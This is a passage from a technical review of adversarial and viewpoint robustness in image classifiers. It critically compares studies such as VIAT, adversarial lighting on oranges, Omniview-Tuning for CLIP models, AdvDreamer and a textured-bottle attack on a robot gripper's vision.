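Every render also had the same plain grey background. Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNet might have used it to tell the renders from the photographs. A network that learned only that distinction, and then guessed evenly among the 30 new labels, would be right 3.3% of the time. AlexNet was right on 10.8% of the held-out images, so the background could account for nearly a third of its correct answers.

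The experiment is good evidence that one 3D model per class is too few, but it provides little evidence about how much a larger collection would help. Alcorn and colleagues expected more models to help, but couldn't test this because they knew of no large public collection of sufficient quality. They had bought about 100 models to get 30 good ones.

### Oranges under coloured light

A classifier's score on renders is only a rough guide to its score on photographs, because it can label a render and a very similar photograph differently. Alcorn and colleagues made 56 pairs by removing an object from a photograph and rendering a 3-D model of the same product in its place, in the same pose. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same top label in 40 of the 56 pairs. The mismatches in the other 16 may come from small errors in matching the pose by hand, or from differences in how the renderer draws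 surfaces and light.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained on renders and tested on photographs. They trained one group of WideResNet networks only on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, including oranges. For a second group, they added 100 renders of oranges under random lighting to the training set, and for a third, 100 renders under adversarial lighting. The renders made up only about 0.2% of each enlarged training set.

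For the random lighting, Liu and colleagues changed each lighting coefficient by up to 0.5 in either direction and drew new values in every epoch. For the adversarial lighting, they followed the gradient in steps of 0.05 until the network made an error or 30 steps had passed. They updated these lights in every epoch against the current network, so this was full adversarial training. Small changes in the light fooled the network early in training, but later the attack needed drastic changes and sometimes did not succeed within 30 steps.

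For the test, they photographed oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The table gives the accuracy on 500 of these photographs, averaged over five networks.

| Training images | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 renders, random lighting | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 renders, adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

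All three groups scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the gain came with no visible loss of accuracy there. The 25-point gap between random and adversarial lighting is the best evidence in this literature that training on examples found with gradients can improve a model's performance on real photographs. Lighting is also a favourable case for gradients, because it has so many parameters.

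The first 36 points are harder to explain because no group was trained on renders under ordinary light. Some of that gain could come simply from training on more images of oranges against plain backgrounds.

The test is also very narrow, because every photograph shows an orange. A program that always answered "orange" would score 100%. The CIFAR-100 results rule out that strategy, but the networks might still have learned to call any round object in strange light an orange. Photographing apples under the same projector would have tested this. Liu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary, and a result for one fruit in one laboratory is little evidence about the other 99 classes.

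### Training on bad viewpoints of many objects

*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, published in 2023, used several objects per class and included a comparison with random views. Its method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), applies the min-max objective to camera positions. With w for the classifier's weights and p for a distribution of viewpoints around one object, the objective is

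min over w of the sum over objects of [ max over p of (average loss over views drawn from p + λ × entropy of p) ]

The search in square brackets works like ViewFool's, but it represents the bad viewpoints with a mixture of up to 15 bell-shaped distributions instead of one, so it can cover several separate regions.

The training has five steps:

1. Fit a radiance field to each object. The collection contains 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Nine objects in each class are for training and one is for testing.
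2. Search for bad viewpoints around every training object, using the ordinary classifier as the target. The search runs for 50 iterations and samples 100 views in each.
3. In each later epoch, pick one object per class at random and continue its search for ten iterations against the current classifier. Leave the other distributions as they are.
4. Draw viewpoints for training. About half the time, use the object's own distribution, and otherwise borrow the distribution of another object in the same class.
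5. Render these views, mix them with ImageNet photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32, and update the classifier. Training continues in this way for 60 epochs.

Step 3 saves most of the computation. A full search for all 900 training objects takes about 4.5 million renders, while the partial update takes about 100,000. A faster kind of radiance field also helps. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, reports that ViewFool needed eight hours per object on one graphics card and the new search needed three minutes. At those rates, 900 objects would take 300 days with ViewFool and 45 hours with the new search.

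The borrowing in step 4 works because the classifier tends to misclassify objects of the same class from similar angles, as Ruan and colleagues illustrate with several sofas. Without borrowing, the distributions narrow late in training and the classifier overfits to the few views that remain. Borrowing keeps the views varied, although a view that causes an error on one sofa won't always cause one on another.

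### What the search adds to random views

VIAT's results include the comparison missing from Jain and colleagues' study. The next table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 100 classes and on renders from bad viewpoints. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and "common views" are the angles from which ImageNet photographs usually show each class.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, bad views |
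|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| With random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, single bell | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Training on random views provides about half of VIAT's gain for ResNet-50 and 71% of it for ViT-B/16. Searching for hard views adds 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16. Training on hard cases is therefore worthwhile here, but comparing VIAT only with the original classifier would have greatly overstated the benefit of the search.

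The test somewhat favours VIAT because it searches for the same kind of bad view that VIAT trains on. The table doesn't give accuracy on randomly chosen views, where the two methods may differ less. The attack seems to have been run afresh against each model, so these would be regenerated counterexamples.

The mixture adds little on these bad views. VIAT with a single Gaussian comes within about one point of the full version, and with only 100 held-out objects, a difference that small could easily be chance. ResNet-50 gains more from the mixture, 4.7 points, when ViewFool generates the attack.

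Training with VIAT changed accuracy on photographs by at most about 0.3 points, whereas the ResNet-50 in Jain and colleagues' study lost 1.3 to 2 points on unaltered images. VIAT trains on 32 photographs for every render and keeps all the original data, which probably explains much of the difference.

VIAT also did far better on unseen objects than Alcorn and colleagues did with AlexNet. It trained on nine objects per class and gave the renders their ordinary labels. Its task was easier too, because its camera moves around roughly upright objects, while Alcorn and colleagues' objects can be rotated in any direction and can be far away.

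### From renders to photographs

The gains are much smaller outside the training collection. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* also tests ResNet-50 on other datasets, using only the classes they share with its own dataset.

| Test images | Photographs only | With random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V (renders of bad viewpoints) | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
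| MIRO (objects seen from all round) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| CO3D (views of everyday objects) | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL (objects seen from a drone) | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers find hard) | 19.03% | 18.65% | 20.32% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |

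VIAT gained 51 points on rendered bad views of held-out objects but only 1.5 points on ObjectNet. Training on random views gained almost nothing on ObjectNet, CO3D or OOWL. VIAT is ahead on all seven datasets, which looks like more than luck, but one lucky training run would raise all seven scores together, and the table doesn't report repeated runs.

VIAT gained 1.5 points on ImageNet-R, as much as on ObjectNet. But ImageNet-R tests whether a classifier recognises a drawing or a toy, which has little to do with viewpoint. Part of the small improvement on photographs may therefore come from more varied training data in general, rather than from better handling of unusual views.

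The training may still help on photographs taken from bad viewpoints, even though the average gains are small, since most photographs show objects from easy angles. If 5% of a test set consisted of bad views and retraining corrected half of the errors on them, overall accuracy could rise by at most 2.5 points. The larger gain on MIRO, 8.5 points, fits this explanation, because MIRO shows each object from all sides. A test that used only photographs taken from bad viewpoints would show whether the training works on them.

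Tests on Objectron, a collection of videos of real objects, gave similarly mixed results. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points for cameras and 3.2 for computers, but by only 1.4 for mugs, 0.9 for chairs and 0.5 for shoes. These results don't include a model trained on random views, so it is unclear whether the search for bad views helped.

The VIAT researchers also built ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 renders from bad viewpoints. ViT-B/16 with VIAT scored 75.49% on it, while the best of 40 existing models scored 29.37%. The benchmark shows 1,000 synthetic objects from the same 100 classes, and these appear to be the same objects as in the training collection. If so, VIAT had trained on 900 of them. The 83.13% on held-out objects is less impressive but better evidence, because those objects were new to the classifier.

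### A guarantee for nearby views

Ruan and colleagues also propose a method called ViewRS, which gives a guarantee that a failed attack can't. It averages the classifier's outputs over many views, each shifted from the original by a random amount. If the correct label's average probability is high enough, no small shift of the camera can change the averaged answer. The safe distance is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

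where σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts, p is the average probability of the correct label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.1. If p rises to 0.977, the radius doubles to 0.2.

The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original one, and it holds only with high probability because the software estimates p from a sample. ViewRS also needs a radiance field to render the shifted views, so it can certify an object that somebody has already scanned, but not a single photograph of a new object.

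### Models trained on web images

Large vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, mostly from the web. These pictures show far more objects and angles than ImageNet does. CLIP, one of the best known of these models, turns each picture and each sentence into a list of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. To classify a picture without further training (called zero-shot classification), it compares the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a bus" and picks the closest.

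The extra data doesn't remove the problem. Ruan and colleagues found that CLIP and BLIP, a related model, still performed poorly on adversarial viewpoints, although both have a reputation for handling unfamiliar images well.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned three OpenCLIP models, pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, to recognise objects from any viewpoint. It adjusted only 3% to 4% of each model's parameters. The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with the "before" figures calculated from the reported gains.

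| Model | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6% | 69.7% | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 53.2% | 69.8% |

Even before this tuning, all three models did better on ImageNet-V+ than the best of the 40 models in the VIAT study, so learning from web images probably helps with viewpoint. The largest model still scored 22 points lower on bad viewpoints than on ordinary photographs. Tuning cut that gap to 7.5 points and slightly raised accuracy on the photographs.

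These gains are smaller than VIAT's but arguably more useful, because the models were much more accurate to begin with and didn't lose accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the tuned models are compared with untuned ones, which doesn't separate the benefit of hard views from the benefit of more views. In addition, ImageNet-V+ consists of renders, and if the tuning data included any of its objects, as VIAT's apparently did, some of the gain would come from familiarity with them.

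Rendered benchmarks also require a 3-D model or many photographs of each object. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph instead. AdvDreamer generates a version of the photograph in which the object has undergone a misleading 3-D transformation. These images caused errors in several vision-language models, even when the background changed. The researchers also reproduced some of them with physical objects, so at least some of the failures don't depend on flaws in the generated pictures.

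These models are harder to score because they answer in sentences. A model may describe a tipped-over chair imprecisely, as "a piece of furniture", or wrongly, as a ladder. Ruan, Liu and colleagues mark the two kinds of mistake separately, which makes sense, but their results therefore aren't directly comparable with a classifier's accuracy.

These results date from 2023 and 2024, and multimodal models have improved greatly since then, so the OpenCLIP figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for the leading models of 2026. The results also don't cover lighting, because VIAT and *Omniview-Tuning* both concentrate on viewpoint.

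### Robots with moving cameras

The viewpoint of a camera on a robot's wrist changes with every movement. Hull and colleagues note that many attacks using differentiable rendering have targeted cars, while robots and drones have received little attention.

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) attacks a neural network that uses images from a gripper's camera to choose each movement towards a can of tomato soup. The attack places a mustard bottle nearby and optimises only the bottle's surface texture, not its pose or the lighting, so that the gripper goes to the bottle instead.

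A solid object suits this attack better than a flat printed patch. A patch appears half as wide when viewed 60 degrees from straight on and 17% as wide at 80 degrees, while a bottle looks much the same size from any side. The attack first optimises the pattern for distant views, where only broad shapes are visible, then adds fine detail for closer ones. It also rewards movements towards the bottle, which keep the bottle in view and let the deception continue.

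Lee and colleagues ran 500 trials for each setting, starting only from positions in which the gripper would normally have reached the can. They optimised the pattern with a differentiable renderer but tested it in the simulator's own renderer, so the attack couldn't rely on peculiarities of one renderer. They report that the attack worked under varied conditions, against networks whose weights it had not used, and in the real world.

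Because the pattern is designed to deceive, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary bottle in an awkward pose or under a harsh lamp would mislead a robot. Researchers could measure that with the same set-up by varying the pose and lighting while leaving the texture unchanged. They could then train the network further on the scenes that cause failures and compare it with one trained on random scenes. The final test would have to use a real gripper, because VIAT's large gains on renders shrank to a point or two on most photographs.
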